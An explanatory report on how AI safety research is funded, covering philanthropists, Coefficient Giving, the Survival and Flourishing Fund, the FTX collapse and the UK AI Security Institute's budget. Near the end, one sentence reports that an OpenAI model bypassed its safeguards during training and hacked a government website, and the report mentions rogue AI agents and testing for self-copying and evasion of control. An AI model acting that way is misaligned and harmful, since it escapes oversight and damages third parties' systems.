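# Who pays for AI safety research: the shift from philanthropy toward governments, AI companies and new AI wealth

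## How AI safety research was paid for before 2023

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including the loss of human control over it. Alignment is the part that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. AI companies do some of this work with their own staff (in-house safety research). The rest happens at universities, charities and independent institutes, and until 2023 a handful of private donors paid for most of it. The main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, with his wife Cari Tuna, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Governments, AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation and the staff of the AI company Anthropic have since begun to pay for such work or promised to.

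### What the work costs, and who would not pay for it

The money went mainly to salaries and computing. At the end of 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that worked on the theory of alignment, had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' survey *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). A researcher inside a company cost more, perhaps $300,000 a year including overheads and computing, though this was a very loose guess in the survey. Groups that ran experiments on AI models also had to rent chips. Tax returns suggest that MIRI's total spending was about 1.6 times its wage bill, while the figure for Redwood Research, a newer charity that experiments on language models, was 3.3 times. Computing probably explains part of the difference.

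Funders also paid to train new researchers. One fellowship for doctoral students cost between $1 million and $2.3 million for each yearly class from 2019 to 2022, according to the grant records in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. Funders paid for policy staff too, including think-tank researchers who studied how governments might handle advanced AI and people who briefed officials on it.

Investors had no reason to pay for AI safety research. Research on the dangers of systems that did not yet exist produced nothing to sell, and if it succeeded, everyone would benefit, including those who had paid nothing. Public science funders exist to support such work, but they have to justify their choices to a wide audience, and most of that audience considered the risk speculative. Karnofsky made the case for private money in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), writing that university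 departments gave researchers little incentive to take up the work and that the few interested government funders seemed tightly constrained. Bill Hibbard, who paid for his own research out of his pension, had described a similar situation in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Universities, companies and government laboratories were all spending heavily on AI itself, while MIRI, which he considered the most important source of work on its general dangers, relied mostly on donations.

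The field's apparent size depended on what counted as AI safety research. AI Impacts counted only groups that said they were working on the risk from machines far more capable than people. It left out computer scientists' long-running work on verifying that software behaves as specified, some of which might have proved relevant, because its relevance was hard to judge and budgets were hard to find. By that count, two institutes, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did almost all the work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them.

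### Elon Musk's gift and the stages of giving

The first large sum came from Elon Musk. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston charity that Tallinn co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Leading AI researchers signed it, and Musk announced that he was giving $10 million for such research.

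Accounts of AI safety funding often fail to distinguish four stages, which Musk's donation illustrates. A pledge is a stated intention to give. A commitment is an announced sum, such as Musk's $10 million. An approved grant is a signed agreement with a particular recipient, and a disbursement is money paid out. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that by July 2015 FLI had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. It planned to award them about $7 million, an average of just under $200,000 per team for up to three years, and to keep $4 million of Musk's money for later. The money then moved slowly through university bureaucracies. AI Impacts assumed that the teams spent none of their grants in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. On that assumption, recording Musk's $10 million as 2015 spending would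 overstate that year's total by the full amount.

Musk capped the first round at $6 million and required FLI to pay it out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Projects lasting only one or two years would have left some of the later years' money unused. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, added $1,186,000, which let FLI support shorter projects. Coefficient Giving also persuaded some applicants to spread their projects over a longer period so that Musk's money could fund them.

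According to Coefficient Giving's write-up of that grant, FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some researchers thought grants that small were hardly worth the paperwork. Several applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between rounds. That may be one reason the funded projects included rather little on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, but Coefficient Giving did not discuss with those applicants why they had left.

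Musk did not become a steady funder of outside research. By 2016 he had moved his attention and much of his money to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. The investor Peter Thiel, an earlier backer of the field, appears to have stopped giving around the same time, according to *Timeline of AI safety*.

### How Coefficient Giving chose what to fund

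Coefficient Giving, which filled this gap, grew out of Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna set up in 2011 to give away his Facebook fortune. At first it mostly advised the couple on where to give. Its recommendations across all causes rose to over $100 million in 2016, of which AI received a small part. Its largest AI grant to that point, $5.5 million, went to a new centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. That grant brought its total for AI risk to around $7.5 million, according to a count repeated in Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It later made policy grants, including to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and the research group GovAI, both of which appear in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*.

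The method came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find where donations do the most good. Coefficient Giving compared causes on three criteria: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (whether more work would help). Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation and now works at Anthropic, discussed each criterion in turn in his 2016 essay.

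He considered AI safety important because he put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10% or more, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought the stakes were high enough to matter even at a low probability. He considered the problem neglected because the field was so small. His main doubt had long been whether it was tractable, since research on a technology decades away might turn out to be irrelevant to it. He changed his mind partly because the technology no longer seemed certain to be decades away, and partly because researchers had shown him technical problems they could already work on, such as how to stop a system that learns from rewards from tampering with its own reward signal. He also argued that even if the early research proved useless, funding it would increase the number of capable people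 thinking about the problem.

This part of the case is weak because, if training people makes a grant worthwhile even when its research fails, it is hard to say what result would show that the grant was a mistake. Karnofsky and his colleagues did look for critics. They asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers outside their circle, had 25, and met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. But a few prominent researchers they thought were sceptical declined to talk, so the sample leaned towards sympathetic researchers.

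A tolerance for failure went with the three criteria. In a 2016 essay on what it called "hits-based giving", Coefficient Giving said it would back work more than 90% likely to fail if the possible gain was large enough. Its worked example compares two grants of $1 million. The first is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The second has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected value is the same:

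1.0 × 500 = 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented

A funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between a safe grant and a long shot with the same expected value. The essay argued that philanthropists are well placed to fund long shots because they don't need to make a profit or satisfy voters. It cited the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research that led to the contraceptive pill. Both examples were picked from successes, and the essay acknowledges in a note that survivorship bias may be at work. Nobody could estimate the odds or payoffs of AI safety grants, so the expected-value formula justified funding long shots in general, but a small staff had to judge which ones to fund.

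Coefficient Giving's staff had close ties to the people they funded. The essay's author had friends and housemates in the same movement as many applicants, and thought that barring them from giving advice or seeking grants would lose too many good ideas. Coefficient Giving's safeguards were to disclose such ties to its own decision-makers, seek out opposing views and consult staff without a personal connection. From August 2017 it no longer wrote publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it supported, which made those ties harder for outsiders to check. The circle was small in other ways too. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was one of the technical advisers who read the first FLI proposals for Coefficient Giving in 2015.

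### Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund and the yearly totals

Tallinn had backed the field from early on, and since 2019 he has given mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes as a "virtual fund" that organises rounds of grants. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the fund spent about $7 million on AI safety in 2022 and about $30 million in its first few years, and ranks it second to Coefficient Giving.

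The Long-Term Future Fund, which began making grants in 2017, served individuals and very small groups. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, a tenth of Coefficient Giving's, and its grants often paid for a few months of independent study or a change of career. It is a pooled fund, meaning that several funders pay for one grant programme. In 2022 about half its money came from direct donations and about 40% from Coefficient Giving. An independent researcher turned down by Coefficient Giving could apply to the fund, where a different committee made the decisions, but much of the fund's money came from the same fortune.

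Cryptocurrency brought a few windfalls, the first to MIRI in 2017. Much larger gifts followed in 2021, when an anonymous donor gave MIRI about $15.6 million and FLI received tokens worth about $665 million on paper. The FLI gift was larger than all other funding in the field combined, but most of it was not spent on research in 2021 or 2022, and the yearly estimates for the field exclude it.

Those estimates are patchy. AI Impacts tried to count money in the year the work took place. The 2019 figure comes from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism careers charity, which used Coefficient Giving's grant records. The 2020 range comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*.

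| Year | Estimated total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | AI Impacts | Groups working explicitly on the risk, companies included |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | AI Impacts | As above |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | AI Impacts | As above |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | AI Impacts | As above |
| 2019 | about $40 million | 80,000 Hours | Effective altruist funding |
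| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | Ord | Work to reduce risk from AI |

Company teams accounted for about $1.6 million of the 2016 figure, which leaves some $5 million for everyone else. The apparent fourfold jump between 2017 and 2019 is partly due to the change of method, because grant records can count several years of funding in the year of the award. For example, Coefficient Giving's 2021 grant to Russell's centre was $11 million over five years. Ord's range is consistent with anything from almost no growth since 2017 to almost fivefold growth, but it is hard to doubt that the field grew, given how many new organisations had appeared.

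### FTX and the cost of depending on a few fortunes

Most of these fortunes began as company shares. A charity cannot pay salaries with shares until someone sells them, and their price may fall before then. When a company lists on the stock market, a lock-up usually stops insiders from selling or transferring most of their shares, often for about six months. Some donors give shares or cash to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that pays charities later, on the donor's advice. The donor cannot take the gift back, but research groups receive none of it until the fund makes grants to them.

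In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, seemed about to overtake the older donors to AI safety research. That February he launched the FTX Future Fund, which aimed to give $100 million in its first year to causes concerned with the long-term future. By August its grants database listed roughly $32 million for AI safety, more than four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent on the subject in all of 2022. The fund granted $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues also led a $580 million investment in Anthropic, which was a purchase of equity rather than a donation.

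FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after a rush of withdrawals exposed an $8 billion shortfall in its accounts. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud and conspiracy. The Future Fund closed, and groups that had counted on its promised grants lost them. Many groups that had received money after 11 August had to return it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that the collapse was still a painful memory for safety organisations in 2026.

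Dependence on a few donors had caused less visible problems long before. In early 2017, AI Impacts warned of a possible "funding cliff" the next year, when a set of academic grants would all end. Dependence could also make grantees less candid. During the 2015 round, Coefficient Giving noticed that FLI had reason to point out weak proposals as its partner, but reason to praise them as a fundraiser. FLI's early estimate of how many first-round proposals were strong turned out to be too generous. A large funder's opinions could also become those of the field. Karnofsky had worried about an "echo chamber" in 2016, and in October 2025 Coefficient Giving, which is also the main funder of Transformer, publicly asked other donors to join in and correct its blind spots.

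Large donors gave the field some stability, because five-year grants like the one to Berkeley let a centre hire in a way that yearly appeals would not. But in November 2022 the remaining large donor, Coefficient Giving, had less money than a year earlier. Karnofsky said its available capital had fallen by less than press estimates of Moskovitz's wealth suggested, because those estimates left out money already in foundations. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, an analysis written that month, questioned whether Coefficient Giving had enough staff to assess another $100 million of grants a year, even if its donors chose to provide it.

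## Coefficient Giving and the other foundations since 2023

The donors who paid for most outside AI safety work before 2023 now give several times as much. Coefficient Giving spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. Its public grant records for 2025 total about $409 million across two funds, and it allocated $1 billion to catastrophic risks for 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, long funded by Jaan Tallinn, increased its yearly giving from $33 million in 2023 to $64 million in 2026. Several smaller foundations grew or started over the same years.

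### Why Coefficient Giving's totals disagree

The $409 million comes from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which adds up grants from two of the funds in Coefficient Giving's public database. In 2025, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund made 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund made 43 worth $85 million. Coefficient Giving's own count for 2025 is lower. In its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it reported committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

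Differences in scope explain part of the gap. Coefficient Giving's figures cover technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and supporting the organisations that recruit them). They exclude biosecurity funding, which was $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in about the first eight months of 2026. The GCR Opportunities Fund also covers risks other than AI, so some of its $85 million may have gone to those.

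The database is also incomplete. At the start of November 2026 it held about $287 million of grants for that year, less than Coefficient Giving had committed in August. It was missing three grants, together worth over $240 million, that Coefficient Giving had announced. Staff also seem to re-date or reclassify old entries, since the 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund fell by about $12 million in two weeks. Some grants may never become public.

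The yearly totals also count commitments, and one made in 2026 may pay for work until 2029, so while giving is growing this fast, the totals are well above the amounts paid out each year. The 2023 figure was counted differently from the later ones, so the size of the 2024 jump is uncertain. Giving has clearly grown, though, since Coefficient Giving's own figures doubled between 2024 and 2025.

### Bigger grants, faster decisions

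Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for the increase. Its staff think AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years, and they expect a wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a grant now is worth more to them than the same grant in two years. A larger field should also be able to make better use of the new donors' money.

Coefficient Giving has loosened its grant approval procedures. A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Most of its grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026.

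The largest grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 and led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. Its founders came from that institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. They plan to use AI systems to speed up theoretical alignment research, and to look both for solutions and for evidence that alignment is hard. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it the organisation's biggest technical safety grant yet.

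Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution consists of a $108 million base and another $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the work needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks, and Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far. Resolution pays well above what universities and nonprofits usually offer, though it cannot match the shares that AI companies give their staff.

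Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. It helped develop "AI control", the study of safeguards meant to hold even if an AI model tries to get around them. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, got $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it in the previous four years.

Staff time now limits grantmaking more than money does. In 2022 outsiders wondered whether Coefficient Giving could assess another $100 million of grants a year. By late 2026 it had 43 people on AI grant teams and was trying to commit ten times that amount. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026), one of its senior grantmakers, estimated that a new colleague would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. He wrote that each unfilled post would usually leave millions of dollars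 unspent for another year.

One reader, who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the fund's temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser replied that good organisations can still be short of money because his team has no time to look at them again, because the extra work would not meet its bar for funding, or because they want money from someone else. He added that many of the new staff would design new organisations and recruit founders for them, which takes much longer than judging applications. His point about staff time is persuasive, but hiring at Coefficient Giving would not help organisations that want a different donor.

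### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving had started looking for founders by December 2025, when it said in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that it received no promising applications for most of the work it wanted done. In September 2026 it turned the search into a standing programme, Project Tailwind. The programme is modelled on institutions in other dangerous industries, such as aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* also announces talent scouts and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. The programme particularly targets staff at AI companies.

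Tailwind borrows its stages from venture capital, as Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out:

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Test an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch an organisation and expand it over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Start something very large, or expand a proven group |

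Promising candidates write a proposal and then pitch to staff in a short meeting, though the strongest may skip the proposal. Software discards submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-written. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that a charity trying to prevent a catastrophe has no signal like the revenue a venture capitalist can watch in a young company. A founder who asks for more money after three months, as the programme encourages, will therefore have little to show except hires and early research.

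### The October 2025 appeal

Coefficient Giving had publicly asked for more donors a year earlier, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). One reason it gave was that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, is badly placed to support some work and sometimes declines opportunities that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding. The appeal's only example was conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy.

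Other groups would take Good Ventures' money but also need money from other donors. The source of a grant affects how people receive policy work. A right-of-centre think tank is more credible with right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Many grantees also don't want any single donor to supply half or more of their income. If a group is near that limit with Good Ventures, a $1 gift from another donor can let it accept roughly $1 more from Good Ventures.

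Coefficient Giving also admitted it had been slow to see that more capable AI models made technical safety research more productive. It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some of that research in the meantime. It also argued that the field was short of money. Philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety in 2024.

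The climate comparison is the weakest part, because the size of another field's budget does not indicate what an extra dollar would achieve in AI safety. Coefficient Giving also said it could usually offer outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It gave no calculation, and it was recruiting donors to advise at the time. Still, one would expect some such advantage if Good Ventures turns down good grants for reasons other than their quality.

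Coefficient Giving then advised over 20 individual donors to AI safety, and dozens by May 2026. Those donors can pay for things Good Ventures won't, and their names can reassure a grantee's audience. But if they rely on the same advisers, they are less likely to notice those advisers' mistakes. The appeal did direct donors to two independent alternatives, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

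### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund makes decisions

Tallinn's fund hands much of the judgement to outsiders. It calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process".

Applicants fill in one form, which also serves as a request for a quick "Speculation Grant". About 40 people, chosen by Tallinn or the fund's advisers, each have $400,000 to $500,000 to give out for these grants, and most successful applicants are paid within a month. A Speculation Grant also guarantees a place in the next main round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.

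Part-time evaluators called recommenders then read the applications. Both 2025 and 2026 had twelve recommenders, with six in the Main Track, three in a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of power, and three in a Fairness Track concerned with people who have little power. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how the value of another dollar depends on how much the applicant already has. The recommenders discuss and revise their curves. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much money to entrust to each one's judgement.

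Software then sends each dollar to the place where its value is highest. Suppose a recommender has $500,000 to allocate. The next dollar to group X is worth 10 points at first, the next dollar to group Y is worth 7, and each value falls by one point for every $100,000 received. X gets the first $300,000, which brings its value down to 7. The two groups split the remaining $200,000 equally:

X: 10 − 4 = 6 points, after $400,000

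Y: 7 − 1 = 6 points, after $100,000

At the end, another dollar would be worth the same to either group. The software also runs a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which averages everyone's curves. The funder can adjust the results before settling the final amounts.

A group can therefore get money without broad agreement. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, nearly all of it from the Freedom Track's three recommenders and none from the synthetic average. The research group GovAI, by contrast, got more than half of its $756,000 from the average. This suits a funder who wants to make unusual bets, but it also lets two or three people commit over $1 million to something their colleagues would not support.

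Recommended amounts can also exceed what is paid. Of the $34.3 million recommended in 2025, about $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if the recipients raised money from other donors.

Tallinn's priorities guide the recommenders. Shapira, one of the 2026 recommenders, divides them into restrictive and constructive efforts in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* The restrictive efforts would slow or constrain AI through certification of large data centres, speed limits on training, liability laws, labels on AI output, committees that could veto the release of a model, and global off-switches. The constructive efforts are based on the assumption that advanced AI may come anyway. They include safety specifications that people can read and check, controls built into computer chips, and AI that improves health care or human reasoning.

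### The 2026 round

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened applications for 2026, Tallinn was the only named funder, but Moskovitz later joined him. The grants announced on 30 September totalled more than double the top of the fund's $14 million to $28 million estimate for the main round. By mid-October the fund had revised the total down by about $1.4 million, to $63.1 million across 115 grants, and warned that details could change again. Totals also exceeded the estimate in every round from late 2022 to 2024, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

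Tallinn supplied $34.1 million of the $63.1 million, almost exactly what the fund recommended on his behalf in 2025. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, supplied the other $29 million and so nearly all the growth, although different people chose the grants. Tallinn's own giving probably rose too, because he also has three smaller rounds pending, on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, and offered $10 million to a new platform, Lightcone Commons, if other donors matched it.

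The Freedom Track's recommendations totaled $31.2 million, compared with an estimate of $2 million to $4 million, making it the largest track. The fund was similarly surprised in 2025, when it found that recommenders had paid little attention to the boundaries between tracks.

The round strained the people running it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender for the fourth time, said there were over 200 applications and an official allowance of 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, he writes that he spent much longer and still felt short of time, though he viewed the process favourably overall.

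There were also disputes over which grants should go ahead. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the process, acknowledged in September that it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. His company did not forward some of the grants that evaluators had recommended, because it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence or to back work likely to inflame public debate about AI.

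For contested cases it had set up a panel of nine outside organisations, which advised on 30 to 35 proposed grants. The company first said the panel could approve or veto grants, but later said this was wrong and that the panel's advice was not binding. Three of the four members it has named (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) had received recommendations from the fund the year before. People who know a small field well enough to advise on it will often be grantees themselves, but they may also be judging their competitors.

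On 3 October the fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, because of public statements it found objectionable. He had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest.

### Longview, Astralis, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences

The other foundations are much smaller, and their 2026 figures are a mix of plans, targets and estimates. The amounts below come from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Some money may appear twice, because these funders give to each other's programmes.

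| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Allocation for catastrophic risks |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target in hiring material since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | up to $100 million | Plan that includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no yearly figure | about $100 million | Target, with over $60 million "mobilized" by August |
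| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Main round, including money not yet paid |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Outside estimate |

Longview, founded in 2018, mainly advises rich donors on where to give and also runs its own funds. Astralis, a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors and spends it mostly on AI safety in Asia, including China, and on AI governance in Europe. It is close to the kind of funder Coefficient Giving had asked for, because it refuses money from large AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy.

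Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, focuses on the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Schmidt Sciences, funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports academic research. It ran three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026. Decisions on two were due in the summer, but by 1 November it had not announced winners for any of the three. The head of its safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July.

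### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

While the large funders grew, the best-known source of small grants shut down. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants a year. Its public records list 20 grants worth $1.2 million for 2025. Its managers announced the closure in August 2026.

In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the fund's managers gave his own reasons for closing it, which did not include a lack of money. The fund had few peers when it began in 2017, but several grantmakers now run large programmes for career changes, technical research and policy. The managers worked on it part-time and had come to think that their other projects did more good. He also cited legal and reputational risks to the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, from the grants he was keenest on, which often went to individuals, companies or work close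 to politics. He had begun to limit what he would consider to fit the host's needs.

The managers retired the fund's name because they thought its reputation depended on their own judgement, which a new team could not inherit. About three-quarters of the remaining $3.7 million or so is going to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, which uses a version of the S-Process. The rest went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which offers small grants on a rolling basis but had not published any by November.

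Beginners can still apply for grants from BlueDot Impact, a training charity. It had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, averaging about $7,200 each, and took over Coefficient Giving's career-change programme in September. Coefficient Giving is one of BlueDot's main funders and gave it $25.6 million in 2025.

### What could make the donors stop

Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn do not answer to voters or shareholders for their giving. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, which recommends almost all of the grants that she and Moskovitz make, so it is not independent of them. Tallinn delegates more of the choice but makes the final decision himself. Grantees can complain, as evaluators did in 2026, but cannot replace a funder.

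The money is unlikely to run out soon. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with about $10 billion more already in Good Ventures. If $1 billion a year went to AI safety and another $1 billion to the couple's other causes, the combined money would last about ten years even if the investments earned nothing. The couple have said they want to give away the vast majority of it as fast as they can. But Moskovitz's personal fortune could fall with the stock market, and Good Ventures has to give its money to charity, but not necessarily to AI safety.

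A change of mind among the donors could have a quicker effect. Good Ventures already declines some grants that its advisers favour, and it could withdraw from a whole area in the same way. Public suspicion may also influence what it funds. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, the couple behind Good Ventures moved their stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and Coefficient Giving now by default gives away any shares it gets by investing in AI companies. Shapira describes Tallinn as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so if the restrictions he pays others to promote slowed the AI industry, they could reduce the wealth he uses to fund that work.

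Funds with many donors have different weaknesses. Astralis says no single donor dominates its pool, so it could lose one and keep operating, but it has to keep persuading the others to give. The Long-Term Future Fund closed while it still had money because the people running it wanted to do other things.

The largest risk may come from the expansion. Redwood's new grant runs out in about 2028 and Epoch's a year later, and by then both will have far bigger payrolls. Coefficient Giving expects new donors to share the cost, and Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results. But *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) found that the expected money depended on two stock market listings. If that money comes late or goes elsewhere, these groups will have to ask Coefficient Giving to renew grants several times larger than their earlier ones.

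## Government safety institutes and the Alignment Project

Since 2023 several governments have set up safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The UK's AI Security Institute had £66 million (about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound) for the financial year that began in April 2025, a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The equivalent US office gets $10 million a year from Congress. Unlike foundations, governments have staff with security clearances and can make laws, but their spending depends on ministers and elections.

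### The UK institute's budget

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. That November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which Hogarth still chairs. The £100 million was start-up money, not a yearly budget, so it is a poor baseline for later funding.

In June 2025 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, set aside £240 million for the institute in her review of government spending. That was part of £2 billion for the government's wider AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published the yearly figures in its research budgets to 2030. The table below gives the planned amounts from DSIT (2025) and their value in 2025/26 prices, assuming inflation of 2% a year, the Bank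 of England's target.

| Financial year | Planned budget | In 2025/26 prices, at 2% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66 million | £66.0 million |
| 2026/27 | £60 million | £58.8 million |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | £57.7 million |
| 2028/29 | £60 million | £56.5 million |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | £55.4 million |

The last row comes from dividing by four years of price rises:

£60 million ÷ 1.02⁴ = £55.4 million

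Under this plan, the institute's budget would have been 16% lower in real terms in 2029/30 than in 2025/26 with inflation at 2%, or 19% lower with inflation at 3%. Keeping the budget at £66 million in real terms for the four years would have cost £277 million at 2% inflation, about £37 million more than ministers had allotted. Research could have been squeezed further because the institute competes with AI companies for specialist staff.

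A footnote to the department's table describes the money as reflecting "planned activity to maintain current operations", which seems inconsistent with a 9% cash cut in the first year. The £66 million may have included one-off costs, but DSIT did not explain the drop. It warned that all its figures were a guide, since it meant to move money between years and away from underperforming programmes. Ministers were planning for an institute that would not grow. Over the same years, they planned to more than double the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk science, from £184 million to £400 million.

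The plan lasted a year. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, Reeves's successor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say which years the money would cover. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the budget to £100 million a year, well above the 2025/26 level even after inflation. If the money must last beyond 2030, the annual rise will be smaller.

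Several security failures had come to light just before the announcement. In September, it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Much of the new money went to bodies other than the institute. The trade association techUK counted more than £415 million for AI security in its *Budget Bytes* (2026), and the institute's £120 million was less than a third of that. The Budget also set up a £40 million unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

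### What the institute does with the money

The AI Security Institute employs over 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies and universities. They test leading AI models before and after release. According to the institute, they study how much a model would help someone planning a cyber-attack, how well its safeguards hold up, and whether it could copy itself or evade human control. They also publish Inspect, testing software that other researchers can use. The institute's budget understates its resources, because it has priority access to the government's computing programme for AI research, which is worth over £1.5 billion.

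Some public evidence suggests that the testing finds vulnerabilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, each list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute discovered, but none from the US centre. However, the companies decide which findings to include in these documents.

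Grants are a smaller part of the institute's work. Its first scheme supported 20 projects on how systems such as financial markets, hospitals and energy grids could cope with failures or misuse of AI. A second, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Its grants range from £50,000 to £200,000, so it can support 25 to 100 projects.

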